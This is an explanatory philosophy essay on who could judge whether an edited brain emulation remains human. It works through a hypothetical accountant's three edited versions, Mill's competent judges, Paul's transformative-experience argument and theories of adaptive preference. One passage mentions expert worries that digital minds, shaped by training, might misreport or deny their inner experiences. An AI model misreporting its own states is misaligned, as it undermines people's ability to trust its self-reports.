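# Who has standing to judge whether an edited mind is still human

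## What is an edited emulation, and what does it take to have standing to judge it?

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person would. No one has built an emulation of a human being. Philosophers discuss the idea because an emulation's operator could copy it or edit it, and no human mind has faced either. An edit is a deliberate change to an emulation's desires, feelings, abilities or memories, made directly in the model rather than through experience or argument. A small edit might make one bad memory less painful, while a large one might leave a worker who wants nothing except work. Someone would then have to judge whether the result is still human, and the several candidates for that role would probably disagree.

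### How emulation, copying and editing would work

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs, while an emulation does so by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if someone asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

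The usual plan for building an emulation starts with recording the living brain's activity. After death, technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image them with electron microscopes. Software traces the neurons and their connections (synapses), and people correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram called a connectome. Modellers then write equations for the neurons and synapses, tune them against the recordings, and connect the model to a simulated or robotic body. The scan destroys the brain, so with this method the biological person does not live on alongside the emulation.

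Emulations would be easy to copy. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, points out that uploads, an older word for emulations, could reproduce almost instantly and that the copies would need no time to grow up. A population of them could double in days or less.

Editing would be much harder, since an editor would have to know which parts of the model carry, say, the wish for company. That wish might not be in the model at all. In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum questions whether a wiring diagram is enough to reproduce a mind, because brain chemistry and other fine detail may matter too. He finds it reasonable to think that a belief is whatever plays the role of a belief, in brain tissue or in silicon, but he finds the same claim much shakier for motives and experiences, which are what the edits in question would change.

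Even an unedited emulation would differ somewhat from the original brain. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, treat faithfulness as something builders trade against cost, and expect several variants to be available. If the software misses synapses, memories could be lost or distorted. Builders might also leave out unwanted biological features, such as the brain's limited oxygen supply. Such an omission is hard to distinguish from an edit, so an "unedited" emulation is not an entirely clear baseline.

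### Where the research stands

Complete wiring diagrams of the nervous system, called connectomes, exist only for very small animals. In September 2026 an international team announced one for the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with 166,700 neurons, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. Six months earlier, Eon Systems had linked a model of about 140,000 fly neurons to a virtual body that walks to food, grooms itself and eats, as described in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). By the company's own account, the model largely lacks learning and internal states such as hunger, and engineers set the links between brain and body by hand. After hobbyists connected the newer map to video games, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies". He explains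 that a connectome gives the number of connections between neurons, but not their exact strength or delay. Dueweke (2025), writing for the Allen Institute, describes a simulation of a whole mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons. A whole human brain has about 86 billion. The largest piece of one mapped at the level of synapses by 2025 was about one cubic millimetre, and people had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons, as Zanichelli and colleagues report. A project that Stanford University launched in November 2026 will instead train an AI model on some 14,000 hours of brain imaging from about 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). That may produce a useful model of human brains in general, but not an emulation of any particular person. None of these systems has a wish for rest or friendship that an editor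 could remove, so the evidence on edited minds has to come from philosophical argument and from people whose minds or circumstances have changed.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom wanted to cast doubt on the assumption that evolution, left alone, will keep producing beings worth caring about. He describes two futures in which it does not. He doesn't predict either, but he counts both as existential disasters, meaning outcomes that destroy humanity or permanently ruin most of its potential.

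In Bostrom's first scenario, "the mindless outsourcers", people upload themselves and make many copies. Engineers learn to isolate single faculties of a mind and combine modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together better and earn more. Uploads begin by renting modules for arithmetic, then for language, and finally hire an executive module that scans their goals and runs their affairs. Some prefer to keep their own faculties, but they lose out to more efficient rivals. The resulting economy could be richer and more intricate than anything today while containing nobody whose welfare matters. Bostrom objects to this outcome because no one would be left to benefit, not because the minds would be digital. He sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind on neurons and a mind on silicon.

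"All work and no fun" is the milder case and the more relevant one here. Consciousness survives, but humour, love, games, art, friendship and other things people enjoy for their own sake become rare or vanish because they no longer pay, while drudgery "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure" does. If uploads can copy themselves freely, their numbers grow faster than the economy, and average income falls until it barely covers the cost of existing. Uploads that spend time on anything unproductive then earn too little to survive.

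In this story, competition produces drudges over many rounds of copying, without anyone intending it. An employer with editing tools could create them in one step.

Bostrom also makes present-day people the judges, almost in passing. He asks whether the strange beings of the first scenario would be "worthwhile from our current point of view", and whether we would favour such a world upon reflection. The drudges might well answer differently. Bostrom does not say they would be unhappy, and competition would presumably favour workers who liked the work.

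### Ines and her three versions

One example will serve throughout. Ines is an accountant. A firm scans her brain, runs the emulation, and keeps an unedited copy in storage. Three edited versions follow.

Version A is an emulation of Ines that asked to feel less fatigue, after learning in full what the edit would do and thinking it over. The edit changed nothing else.

To make Version B, an employer had technicians remove every wish to rest, have friends or leave, and add pride in service. B still remembers that Ines used to look forward to Fridays, but it no longer understands why.

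Version C is a copy of B that remembers no other outlook. As far as C can tell, it has always been like this.

All three say that they are human and that they are content.

A and B differ both in who chose the edit and in how much it took away. Someone who accepts A but objects to B may be objecting to the missing consent or to the missing friendships, and we can't tell which from these two cases alone. Two more cases help separate the objections, one in which Ines asked for B's edit with full information and one in which an employer removed only her fatigue but never asked her. B and C have the same desires, so anyone who judges them differently must think that memory matters.

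### Four senses of "human"

The three versions make the same claim, but the word "human" in it can mean at least four things.

| Sense | The question it asks | Unedited emulation | Version A | Versions B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Is it an organism of the species *Homo sapiens*? | No | No | No |
| Descent | Does it come from a human being? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Psychology | Does it want, feel and think in broadly the ways people do? | Yes, if faithful | Yes | Disputed |
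| Moral community | Does it belong among those who can make full moral claims on one another? | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

The biological sense of "human" is of little use for judging edits, since an emulation doesn't meet it even before anyone edits it. Descent is of little use too, because no edit can change where a mind came from, so the rented arithmetic modules of Bostrom's first scenario would qualify as easily as Version A.

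Most of the disagreement about Version B is about psychology. Version A is within the human range, because some people tire less than others. Version B is harder to place because, although some people have no close friends and some take pride in working themselves to exhaustion, a person who could not even want rest, company or a way out would be very unusual. People don't agree on which of these desires a human mind must have, or how many it can lose. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, shows how loose the notion is. It defines an emulation as a program that behaves "truly as a human" over long periods but allows it to modify itself, and then warns that an uploaded human would be "disconnected from humanity".

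Membership of the moral community is a separate question from all of these. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021), the opening chapter of a collection edited by Clarke, Zohny and Savulescu, discusses the philosopher Jeff McMahan's "superchimp", a chimpanzee that acquires, perhaps by gene editing, the mental capacities of a ten-year-old child. Intuitively, it should have the same moral status as the child, and its species seems irrelevant. The same reasoning would include at least some emulations, but it does not determine which ones. Many philosophers reply that the members are the "persons", but the chapter notes that it is also hard to determine who counts as a person.

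### Three questions that are easy to confuse with this one

Whether Version B is still human is a separate question from whether it is still Ines. An editor could give the emulation another accountant's tastes and memories, and the result would have a perfectly human psychology without being Ines. Copies also raise a logical difficulty. *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, imagines a dying patient whose uploading procedure leaves several minds where there was one. They cannot all be numerically identical to him (one and the same thing), because then they would be identical to each other, and one could not die while the others lived on. The same goes for versions A, B and C. The post suggests asking whether what matters to the patient persists, namely his continuity of consciousness, memories, preferences and ways of thinking. By that measure, A keeps nearly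 everything, B keeps the memories but loses many of the preferences, and C has also lost some of the memories.

Whether an emulation is conscious is a further question. A dog is conscious but not human, and software might show every outward sign of a human psychology yet feel nothing. Mandelbaum notes that the main theories of what makes a state conscious disagree, and that a person's view of what an emulation must include will depend on the theory they hold. If Version B feels nothing, it only says it is content, and even if it does feel something, it may not be human.

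Finally, we can owe a mind moral concern even if it isn't human in any sense. Most people think we owe animals some, though less than we owe people. So judging that Version B is no longer human would not entitle its employer to treat it as equipment. This matters because people have so often used such judgments to justify that kind of treatment.

### A fact to discover or a status to grant

Whether an edited emulation is "still human" is a matter of fact if "human" refers to species or descent. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* stresses that the boundaries between species are porous and that some creatures belong to no species at all, but an emulation is not an organism, so it is not a borderline case. Records of the scan and the copying would establish its descent.

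Psychology is partly a matter of fact. Researchers could test what Version B wants, how it responds to an offer of friendship, and what it does with an idle hour. But tests could not show how much a mind can lose before it stops being a human kind of mind. Somebody has to draw that line, much as legislatures set the age of adulthood. Evidence about how people grow up makes some ages more sensible choices than others, but it doesn't determine the exact age.

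The moral community is the contested case. People grant legal membership, and some jurisdictions grant it to foetuses while others do not. But according to the same chapter, societies that ranked enslaved people below free ones were mistaken, because all ordinary adults have equal moral status. If that is right, and it is very hard to give up, then moral status does not depend on whether a society recognises it. A parliament could therefore make a moral error by making Version B a legal person or by refusing to.

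If being human is a question of fact, whoever judges an edited mind needs to be well placed to know the answer, but if it is a status, they need the right to confer it.

### Two kinds of standing

A person has standing when they have a claim that their judgement should count. The claim may rest on knowledge or on a right to decide, and often one person has the knowledge while another has the right. A surgeon usually knows more than the patient about what an operation will do, but the patient still decides whether to have it. Similarly, the technician who wrote Version B's edit may know better than anyone what it removed, but that knowledge doesn't give the technician a right to decide B's future.

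A stake in the outcome can strengthen someone's claim to decide while making them a less reliable source. Suppose the firm would shut Version B down, or replace it with the stored copy of Ines, if B were found "not human". B would then have more riding on the answer than anyone else, which is normally a strong reason to give it a say. But B may also have a motive to say whatever keeps it running, which is a reason to discount what it reports.

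Stakes also differ in kind. The employer has a stake in the wages it saves, but profiting from another's condition does not earn a say the way living in it does, though it biases judgement just as much. Aristotle argued that some people were natural slaves who needed a master because they lacked the capacity for deliberation and foresight, a conclusion that served his slave-owning society. Biological humans have a subtler interest. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended favouring our own kind by arguing that "it's a human being" is a reason in itself. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* replies that this may seem compelling to us only because we belong to the group it favours.

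Having a stake in the outcome is the most familiar ground for a right to decide, but it also makes a judge more open to suspicion. Courts deal with this by having the interested parties give evidence and someone else rule. Version B could likewise be an important witness in its own case without being the judge.

### Five candidate judges, and who appoints them

The edited mind is the obvious candidate, because it is living the life in question. The unedited original (here the stored copy of Ines, if someone runs it) knows what the edit took away, and may have some right over what others make out of her. Biological humans have the longest experience of being human, and at present they make all the laws. A majority of emulations would know what it is like to exist as software, but anyone able to copy emulations could add voters to their side. The last candidate is idealized reflection, meaning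 what a mind would conclude if it were fully informed, reasoned well and had enough time. This would avoid errors caused by ignorance or haste, but nobody can consult it directly, so some actual person has to decide whose reflection counts and guess where it would lead.

Someone has to choose among the five, and that choice is itself a judgement. If a human court appoints the unedited Ines, biological humans have still decided, by choosing the judge, and any emulation can ask who appointed the court. Letting the candidates choose does not solve this, since each might well nominate itself.

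The regress can stop in a few ways. Sometimes every candidate judge gives the same answer, as may be true for Version A, so the choice of judge doesn't matter. Sometimes a rule could be set in advance. Ines might name a judge before the scan, when nobody had yet been edited, although she would then be binding later minds whose wishes she does not share. If neither applies, whoever controls the hardware settles the question by acting. For Version B that is the employer, who could also edit B to agree that the employer should be the judge.

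## What can the edited mind's own testimony show?

Version B is the only candidate judge that lives Version B's life. The technicians can list what they removed, and the stored Ines could say how much she would hate to lose it, but if B feels anything, it knows something about those feelings that everyone else has to infer. Philosophers use the term "first-person authority" for the idea that a person's account of their own feelings and wishes normally outranks anyone else's.

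### Outsiders have often judged badly

People who overrule such accounts have often been wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives Nomy Arpaly's example of families who don't believe a relative's reports of depression. Arpaly thinks they overestimate their ability to imagine the illness, and so dismiss the testimony that could have corrected them. Philosophers call it testimonial injustice when listeners discount someone's word out of prejudice against that person's group, and emulations would be an easy target for it.

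Expertise helps less than one might expect. *Patient and healthcare professional perceptions of colostomy-related problems* reports a survey of 156 surgeons, nurses, trainees and medical students about life with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag. The participants chose the seven problems they thought worst from a list of 17, then ranked a set of patients' responses. About half gave rankings that matched the patients' own poorly. Only 30% chose stool consistency, one of the seven problems in the score developed with patients, while almost 80% chose the frequency of changing the bag, which is not in the score.

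Outsiders also tend to overestimate how bad a condition is to live with. Members of the public often rate a health condition as worse than the patients who have it do, according to *Misremembering colostomies?*, and Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2011) note in *After Adversity Strikes* that people frequently underestimate their ability to adapt to misfortune. So if the stored Ines were horrified by B's life, she might partly be making the same mistake. But the comparison is limited, because B's edit removed the wishes for friends and rest, which a colostomy patient keeps and uses, in part, to judge how life is going.

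### Mill's competent judges

An obvious compromise is to ask someone who has lived both ways. John Stuart Mill proposed this test for comparing pleasures in *Utilitarianism* (1861). The better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, setting aside any feeling that they ought to prefer it. If they disagree, the majority decides. Mill thought this verdict was final because nobody else can compare the two. He discounted a fool's opinion that a satisfied fool is better off than a dissatisfied Socrates, because the fool has known only his own kind of life.

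On a quick reading, B qualifies as the judge under the test, because it has Ines's memories of friends and free evenings as well as its own experience of wanting only work, while the stored Ines has never lived as B.

But Mill's judges must be "equally capable of appreciating and enjoying" both ways of life, as well as acquainted with them. B remembers that Ines looked forward to Fridays and can't see why, so it has a record of that pleasure but apparently not the capacity for it. Mill discusses a human version of this case. Some people lose their youthful enthusiasm for noble things and sink into indolence and selfishness, so they look like experienced judges who have chosen the lower pleasures. Mill replies that they lost the capacity for the higher pleasures before they settled for the lower ones. He compares this capacity to a tender plant and says it dies in most young people if their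 work and company don't exercise it. Mill thought an unsuitable occupation destroyed the capacity over years, whereas B's employer seems to have removed it in one step.

Mill's reply seems too convenient, because if anyone who prefers the lower pleasure must have lost the capacity for the higher, no testimony could ever count against him. Nobody can check whether his lapsed enthusiasts lost that capacity, but somebody can check in B's case, because the technicians recorded the edit before B gave any opinion. But the record shows only that they removed B's *wish* for friends. B might still enjoy an evening with one if somebody arranged it, and that would be worth trying before anyone disqualified B as a judge.

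Version A easily passes Mill's test because it has experienced both more and less fatigue and has lost nothing else. Version C remembers only one outlook, so it fails. To get a competent judge of B's life, someone would probably have to restore B's old wishes while preserving its memories of life as B and its pride in service.

Medicine offers a rough analogue, because surgeons can reverse some colostomies. *Misremembering colostomies?* reports a survey of 567 members of the public and 195 colostomy patients, 100 of whom had regained normal bowel function. The researchers used the time trade-off, in which people say how many years of life they would give up to spend the rest in full health. Former patients gave life with a colostomy a much lower value than current patients did. *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation* puts the gap at 0.20, on a scale where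 1 is full health and 0 is a state as bad as death. Both groups had known both conditions, since current patients had lived without a colostomy before their operations, so Mill's majority would depend on how many colostomies surgeons had happened to reverse.

Faulty memory may explain some of this. In *Breast cancer survivors' recollection of their quality of life*, women recalled their earlier condition on seven of ten scales as worse than they had rated it at the time. On the scale for managing work and daily activities, the average rating was 72 out of 100 at the time and 41 in recollection. A restored B might also exaggerate how bleak its working life had been, and the current B might misremember Ines's life. With emulations, unlike patients, someone could check by starting the stored copy and asking Ines directly.

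Mill also limited his judges to saying which way of life is more agreeable to the feelings, "apart from its moral attributes and from its consequences". A fully qualified judge could report that Ines's life was better to live than B's without giving an opinion on whether B is human.

### Paul's vampires

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines a one-time chance to become a vampire. In her scenario, vampires drink the blood of cows and chickens, so nobody has to die. All your friends have already converted, and they love it and would never go back, but they can't explain why to a human.

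Such a change would be transformative in two ways. It would teach you what being a vampire is like, and it would alter your core preferences. The converts' testimony is valuable because you have no other access to the experience, but it is also suspect because they now judge their new life by a vampire's preferences. One of Paul's converts is a vegetarian neighbour, a practising Buddhist whom a vampire bit against her will. She too now loves being a vampire. Her case is the closest to B's, and her delight is hard to take as a sign that the bite was good for her, since the bite may simply make people love being vampires. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), Paul raises the worry that the converts' desires may have been twisted, and describes refusing the bite as embracing one's humanity.

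Paul accepts that other people's testimony, including the converts', carries information, but she says it is incomplete. She asks what a person should choose beforehand, while B's judges would be judging an edit that has already happened. Still, her argument complicates the variant case in which Ines asks for B's edit herself, with full information. If Paul is right, the technicians could tell Ines everything they know and she still wouldn't know what it is like to want nothing but work. Version A's edit is less troubling in this respect, since Ines already knows what it is like to feel rested.

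### Bloom's replies

In *Arguing with the Vampire*, the psychologist Paul Bloom (2019) answers L. A. Paul with a dialogue in which a vampire tries to persuade a hesitant human in a Singapore bar. The human says he doesn't want to love drinking blood, because he would hate it now. The vampire replies that preferences change all the time. People get used to a small, smelly flat, children who find kissing disgusting change their minds at puberty, and someone who dislikes jazz might take a course and end up loving it. Not having a preference yet is, by itself, a weak objection to acquiring it, just as disliking jazz now is no reason to refuse the course.

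The vampire also responds to Paul's point that a woman can learn from data about other parents only what happened to other people. The vampire says nobody would turn down antibiotics on those grounds. People are often bad at predicting what will make them happy even in ordinary cases. When they can't imagine an experience at all, they should rely *more* on those who have had it. Several philosophers argue similarly. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, reviews models of rational choice in which people use testimony to estimate how much they would value a transformative outcome.

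This argument works well for durian, the strong-smelling fruit that Bloom's human is afraid to try. Eating durian leaves a person's standards more or less unchanged, so reports from people who have tried it are relevant to what a newcomer would think. But even here, it matters whose reports we use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sarah Moss's point that if half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous but only a tenth of those who decline pain relief do, a woman who plans to decline it can't take one half as her own chance of finding it miraculous. For the same reason, reports from people who took up hard work and came to love it may be weak evidence about B, whose love of work came from an edit.

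The one lasting objection from Bloom's human is moral. He thinks it is wrong to treat people as food. Becoming a vampire would change his mind, and he doesn't want that any more than he would want to come to think that molesting children is fine. Bloom's general point is that people who think their moral views are correct shouldn't want them to change. The vampire scoffs at this but later says she accepts it. The objection matters for B because the technicians may have removed moral beliefs as well as tastes. If Ines believed that people owe their friends time, or that nobody should belong wholly to an employer, then B's indifference to those ideas is a change in moral outlook, and B's ease with that change is no evidence that the new outlook is right.

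Bloom also retells an example from the philosopher Kieran Setiya. A couple could conceive a healthy child by waiting a week, but they don't wait, and their son has chronic joint pain. He is glad to be alive. They love him and can't wish they had waited, although they admit waiting would have been the better choice. B's gladness could likewise be sincere, and even reasonable, while the decision to make the edit was a bad one.

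### Treatments that change the standard

Paul (2019), in her *Reply to Symposiasts*, answers Bloom with a blunter case. She supposes that everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy seems happy afterwards, and that experts predict you would too. Nobody would call that a good reason to have one. If the operation itself makes people glad they had it, their gladness is not an independent way to assess it.

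Paul and Healy (2018), in *Transformative Treatments*, raise this as a problem for experiments. They imagine psychologists who randomly assign students to a vampire's bite or a control group. Only a few students favour becoming vampires before the experiment, but every bitten student does afterwards. The experiment shows that the bite caused the change, but not how. The bite might have revealed a preference the students had all along or replaced their preferences with new ones, and the before-and-after data would look the same. Replacement would also invalidate the comparison. Paul and Healy liken it to an assistant pushing the subjects out through a side door and bringing in other people for the final interview.

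Paul and Healy's second example is an introductory economics course after which students become more selfish. Some students say the course changed the kind of person they are, and others say it helped them think clearly. A sceptic can explain away both answers by supposing that the first group is embarrassed about its earlier foolishness and that the second has been indoctrinated. They conclude that subjects' testimony can alert a researcher to a possible replacement but can't establish one.

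Emulation would remove one of the difficulties they describe. Social scientists compare groups because they can never observe the same person both with and without a treatment. With Ines, they could run the stored copy beside B and compare the two. They could also read the edit. If it deleted a wish for friends and added pride, it replaced preferences, and B's opinion about whether it did so adds little. But this assumes that the technicians understand what they changed, and an edit to one desire could easily disturb others.

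Milder versions of the problem occur in ordinary research. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* describes a programme, reported in 1979, that was meant to make people less dogmatic. Afterwards the participants rated themselves as *more* dogmatic, although in interviews they said it had done them good. The researchers thought the programme had changed the participants' idea of what counts as dogmatic. They suggested asking people after such a programme to rate themselves both as they were before it and as they are now, so that both ratings would use the same standard. That would not help with B, because B would rate Ines's life by the standard the employer installed.

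According to *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, a person's standard can shift in three ways, and B's edit might have caused all of them. B may call a day good that Ines would have called tolerable. B may no longer count friendship towards a good life. B may also now take "a good life" to mean simply one in which the work gets done. Such shifts are not always errors. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* notes that patients' revised standards can reflect adaptation and coping, and that researchers arguably need not worry about this. Whether the same is true of B depends partly on what makes an adapted preference suspect, and theories differ on that. But B, unlike a patient who copes, did nothing to reach the new standard.

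### How much should "I am human and content" count?

These arguments all turn on what B would have said if the edit had done it harm. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the point exact. Call a mind intact if it still has a broadly human psychology, and damaged if it has lost too much of one. The report is the sentence "I am human and content". Then:

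P(intact | report) = P(report | intact) × P(intact) ÷ [P(report | intact) × P(intact) + P(report | damaged) × P(damaged)]

Suppose, for illustration, that the mind is as likely to be intact as damaged, a prior of 0.5, and that an intact mind would give the report 95% of the time. The probability that the mind is intact, given the report, then depends on how often a damaged mind would give the same report.

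| Chance that a damaged mind gives the report | Probability that the mind is intact, after the report |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.49 |
| 95% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.66 |
| 20% | 0.83 |
| 5% | 0.95 |

In the 20% row, for example, the calculation is 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.10), or about 0.83. In the 95% row, the report makes no difference, however sincere it is. In the top row, it counts very slightly against the mind, because there edited minds report contentment a little more often than intact ones do.

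The same words are therefore stronger evidence from some versions than from others. Version A's edit touched only fatigue. If it had accidentally destroyed A's interest in other people, A would probably notice and complain, so A belongs near the bottom of the table. B's edit added pride and removed the wishes that a complaint would have expressed, so B belongs near the top. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a paper on whether to believe what language models say about themselves, similarly requires that a machine's report be connected to an inner state to count as evidence of that state. Otherwise the report is mainly evidence of where it came from, which in B's case may be B's employer.

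The prior also matters. Someone who has read the record of B's edit might start at 0.1 instead of 0.5. Then even a report that only 20% of damaged minds would give raises the probability to only 0.35.

### When an objection tells us more

Now suppose B complains, even though the employer paid for an edit that was supposed to make complaining impossible or nearly so.

Here the question is whether B's life is going well for B, again starting from even odds. Suppose the edit works so thoroughly that B approves of its life 98% of the time if it is going well and 95% of the time if it is going badly. Because B would almost always approve, approval raises the probability that its life is going well only from 0.50 to 0.51. An objection is rare either way, but it is two and a half times as likely if B's life is going badly (5% versus 2%), so it raises the probability that its life is going badly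 from 0.50 to 0.71.

The objection's force depends on that ratio, and surprise alone would not be enough. The complaint would be no evidence about B's life if it came from a software fault that is equally likely in good lives and bad ones, or if a rival firm had planted it. A specific complaint is harder to explain away like this. If B says that it keeps opening old messages from a friend and doesn't know why, a random fault is an unlikely cause.

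We don't know how often such complaints would get through. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, asked about the related possibility that digital minds might wrongly deny having experiences. One reason given to expect this was that current training methods steer AI systems away from claiming consciousness. But many of the experts thought that few or no digital minds would deny their experiences, and one reason given for this view was that it may be hard to make an intelligent system lie consistently about them. If it is also hard to make a mind hide its discontent, some complaints would get through despite an employer's edit, and B's continued silence would be somewhat stronger evidence than the figures above suggest.

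B looks more human when it complains that it misses its friends than when it says it is content. The complaint is evidence that its life is going badly, but also that its wish for friends survived the edit.

### The enthusiast who stays enthusiastic

A mind's approval can be uninformative even if nobody has edited it. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 22 people who work on biostasis, the preservation of people in the hope of reviving them later. Sixteen of them (73%) at least leaned towards thinking that an optimal brain emulation would be a genuine revival of the person. One respondent remarked that a faithful emulation of someone who had been enthusiastic about surviving this way would remain enthusiastic "by definition of faithful emulation". An emulation of someone with philosophical doubts would presumably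 be uneasy, unless the person had come to accept the idea beforehand.

The respondent was talking about personal survival, but the point also applies to the claim "I am human". Ines believed all her life that she was human, so a faithful emulation of her will believe it too, whether or not it is true of the emulation. If the emulation says it is human, that is evidence that the copying went well. It would be more interesting if a lifelong sceptic's emulation woke up convinced that it had survived. The emulation might have learned something from the experience, but someone would first have to rule out an error in the scan.

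### Which senses of "human" can testimony reach?

An edited mind's testimony has no bearing on its species, and it is much weaker evidence about its descent than the scan records are. An editor could give Ines's memories to a mind that came from someone else. Version C sincerely but mistakenly says that it has always been as it is now.

The edited mind can contribute most on questions about its psychology, though its general verdict on itself is the least useful part of its testimony. Judges would learn more by asking B why Ines looked forward to Fridays, or what is funny about a particular joke. The answers would be samples of B's psychology, informative even if B misunderstood its own condition, and harder to engineer than a one-sentence verdict. B's reports are also still the best evidence anyone has of what its days feel like, to the extent that the edit left those reports connected to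 its feelings. Although Paul distrusts the testimony of vampires, she thinks that people with experiences very unlike our own may have privileged access to them, and that we should give their judgements more credence than our imaginations suggest.

Contentment has little to do with membership of the moral community, since unhappy people belong to it as fully as happy ones. If membership depends on abilities such as reasoning and making claims, B could show that it has them by arguing its case well, even if the case were mistaken. If B instead argued articulately, and with evident pride, that it was only a piece of the firm's equipment, the speech would be some evidence against that claim, because it would show the same abilities.

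## When is contentment only an adaptation to circumstances?

People whose minds have not been edited also come to like circumstances they cannot change. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person's limited options or bad circumstances have shaped it, and they have argued for more than forty years about how much respect such preferences deserve. Their theories were meant for people such as poor villagers and unhappy wives, but several of these theories can also be used to test Ines's three versions.

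### The fox and the grapes

The modern debate began with Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), which uses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes, decides they are sour and stops wanting them. Elster was criticising the form of utilitarianism that judges a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. A utilitarian of this kind sees no loss in keeping the grapes from a fox who doesn't want them. Elster asked why satisfying wants should be the measure of justice when a lack of options may already have shaped those wants.

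Elster contrasted adaptive preference with character planning, in which a person notices a limit and deliberately adjusts to it. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) sets out the differences he saw. The fox's change happens without his awareness, tends to go further than it needs to, and usually involves disparaging what is out of reach. A planner is more likely to learn to value what is available, as an injured pianist might by taking up conducting. Version A is close to character planning, since Ines knew what she was changing and why.

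A person can settle for second best without forming an adaptive preference. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, imagines a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer, and who learns that she has no great talent for music. She can now choose philosophy over law without changing her ranking. Her preference is adaptive only if she comes to prefer philosophy to composing, so that she would turn down a composer's life even if she could have it. By this standard, many contented people have no adaptive preference. Enoch mentions people with permanent colostomies who are happier than they expected to be but would still rather live without one. So asking B whether it would take friends and free evenings if nobody had to give anything up for them would be more useful than asking whether it is content.

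B would presumably decline them, as the fox would decline the grapes. Both have desires that fit their circumstances equally well. But the fox changed his own mind, if unknowingly, because he couldn't have what he wanted, while B's employer removed B's wish for rest to avoid having to offer any. Whether to call B's preferences "adaptive" is partly a matter of terminology. It is more important to ask what makes adaptive preferences suspect and whether B's have the same fault.

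### Four accounts of the fault

Colburn objects to adaptive preferences because they depend on covert influence. He takes autonomy to mean deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. An influence is covert if it can explain a person's preference only while it stays hidden from them. The fox could not go on believing that the grapes were sour if he knew that he believed it only because he couldn't reach them. Colburn does not object to unconscious influences in general. Hunger usually arises without a conscious decision, and nobody thinks that wanting dinner is a failure of autonomy.

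The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum look instead at what the person lacks. Sen argued that people in lasting hardship learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so their happiness is a poor measure of their wellbeing. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes this as a widely voiced reason for rejecting happiness as an account of wellbeing. Nussbaum, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, describes Jayamma, an Indian woman who worked at a brick kiln where women earned less than men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion. Jayamma did not protest, because she thought things would always be this way. Nussbaum does not think this makes the wages acceptable. She judges such cases against a list of central capabilities, which are things everyone should be able to do or be, including health, friendship and play. She holds that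 people must have these opportunities but need not use them.

The philosopher Serene Khader's test for an adaptive preference has two main parts. The preference must conflict with the person's basic flourishing, and it must have formed in bad conditions and probably change in better ones. In *Adaptive Preferences*, Khader also discusses how outsiders can mistake another culture's idea of a good life, or a sensible bargain in a bad situation, for an adaptive preference. As one safeguard, she recommends assuming that people generally desire their own flourishing.

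Enoch's test concerns injustice. He discusses a woman in a patriarchal society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need, and who wholeheartedly approves of doing so. Many philosophers, following Harry Frankfurt, think that a desire is a person's own if it agrees with her desires about what to desire. By that standard the hungry woman is fully autonomous, and so would B be if the edit were thorough enough. Enoch finds this implausible because a social order that wrongs the woman shaped her preference. He doesn't object to the preference's content, since a woman in a society without such norms might make the same sacrifice out of pure love. The worse the injustice and the larger its part in shaping a preference, the less the preference is the person's own.

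The injustice must also cause the contentment in the right way. Enoch imagines a kidnapper who locks someone in a room for years with a piano and little else. If the victim comes to love playing and keeps it up after release, that love may be entirely the victim's own.

### Applying the tests to Ines's versions

| Test | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert influence: must the cause stay hidden to explain the preference? | No | Probably, until B learns of the edit | Probably, until C learns of the edit |
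| Deprivation: does the preference accept the loss of central goods? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Flourishing: does it conflict with basic flourishing, and would better conditions probably change it? | No | Yes to the first part, unknown for the second | Yes to the first part, less likely for the second |
| Injustice: did a wrong to this mind shape it? | No, unless injustice lay behind Ines's request | Yes, if B is the mind the employer edited | Disputed, because C began as a copy |

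Much of the disagreement is about whether to judge a preference by how it arose or by what it leads a person to accept. If Ines had asked for B's edit herself, in fair conditions, Colburn and Enoch would have little to object to. She would not even need to understand how the edit worked, since Colburn allows that someone might openly decide to change and then hand themselves over to an expert in hidden persuasion. Sen and Nussbaum could still object that the resulting mind goes without friendship and play. If instead an employer had removed only her fatigue, without asking her, the edit would pass a test of deprivation, but Enoch thinks a preference changed by unjust means can fail to be a person's own even if the change was for the better.

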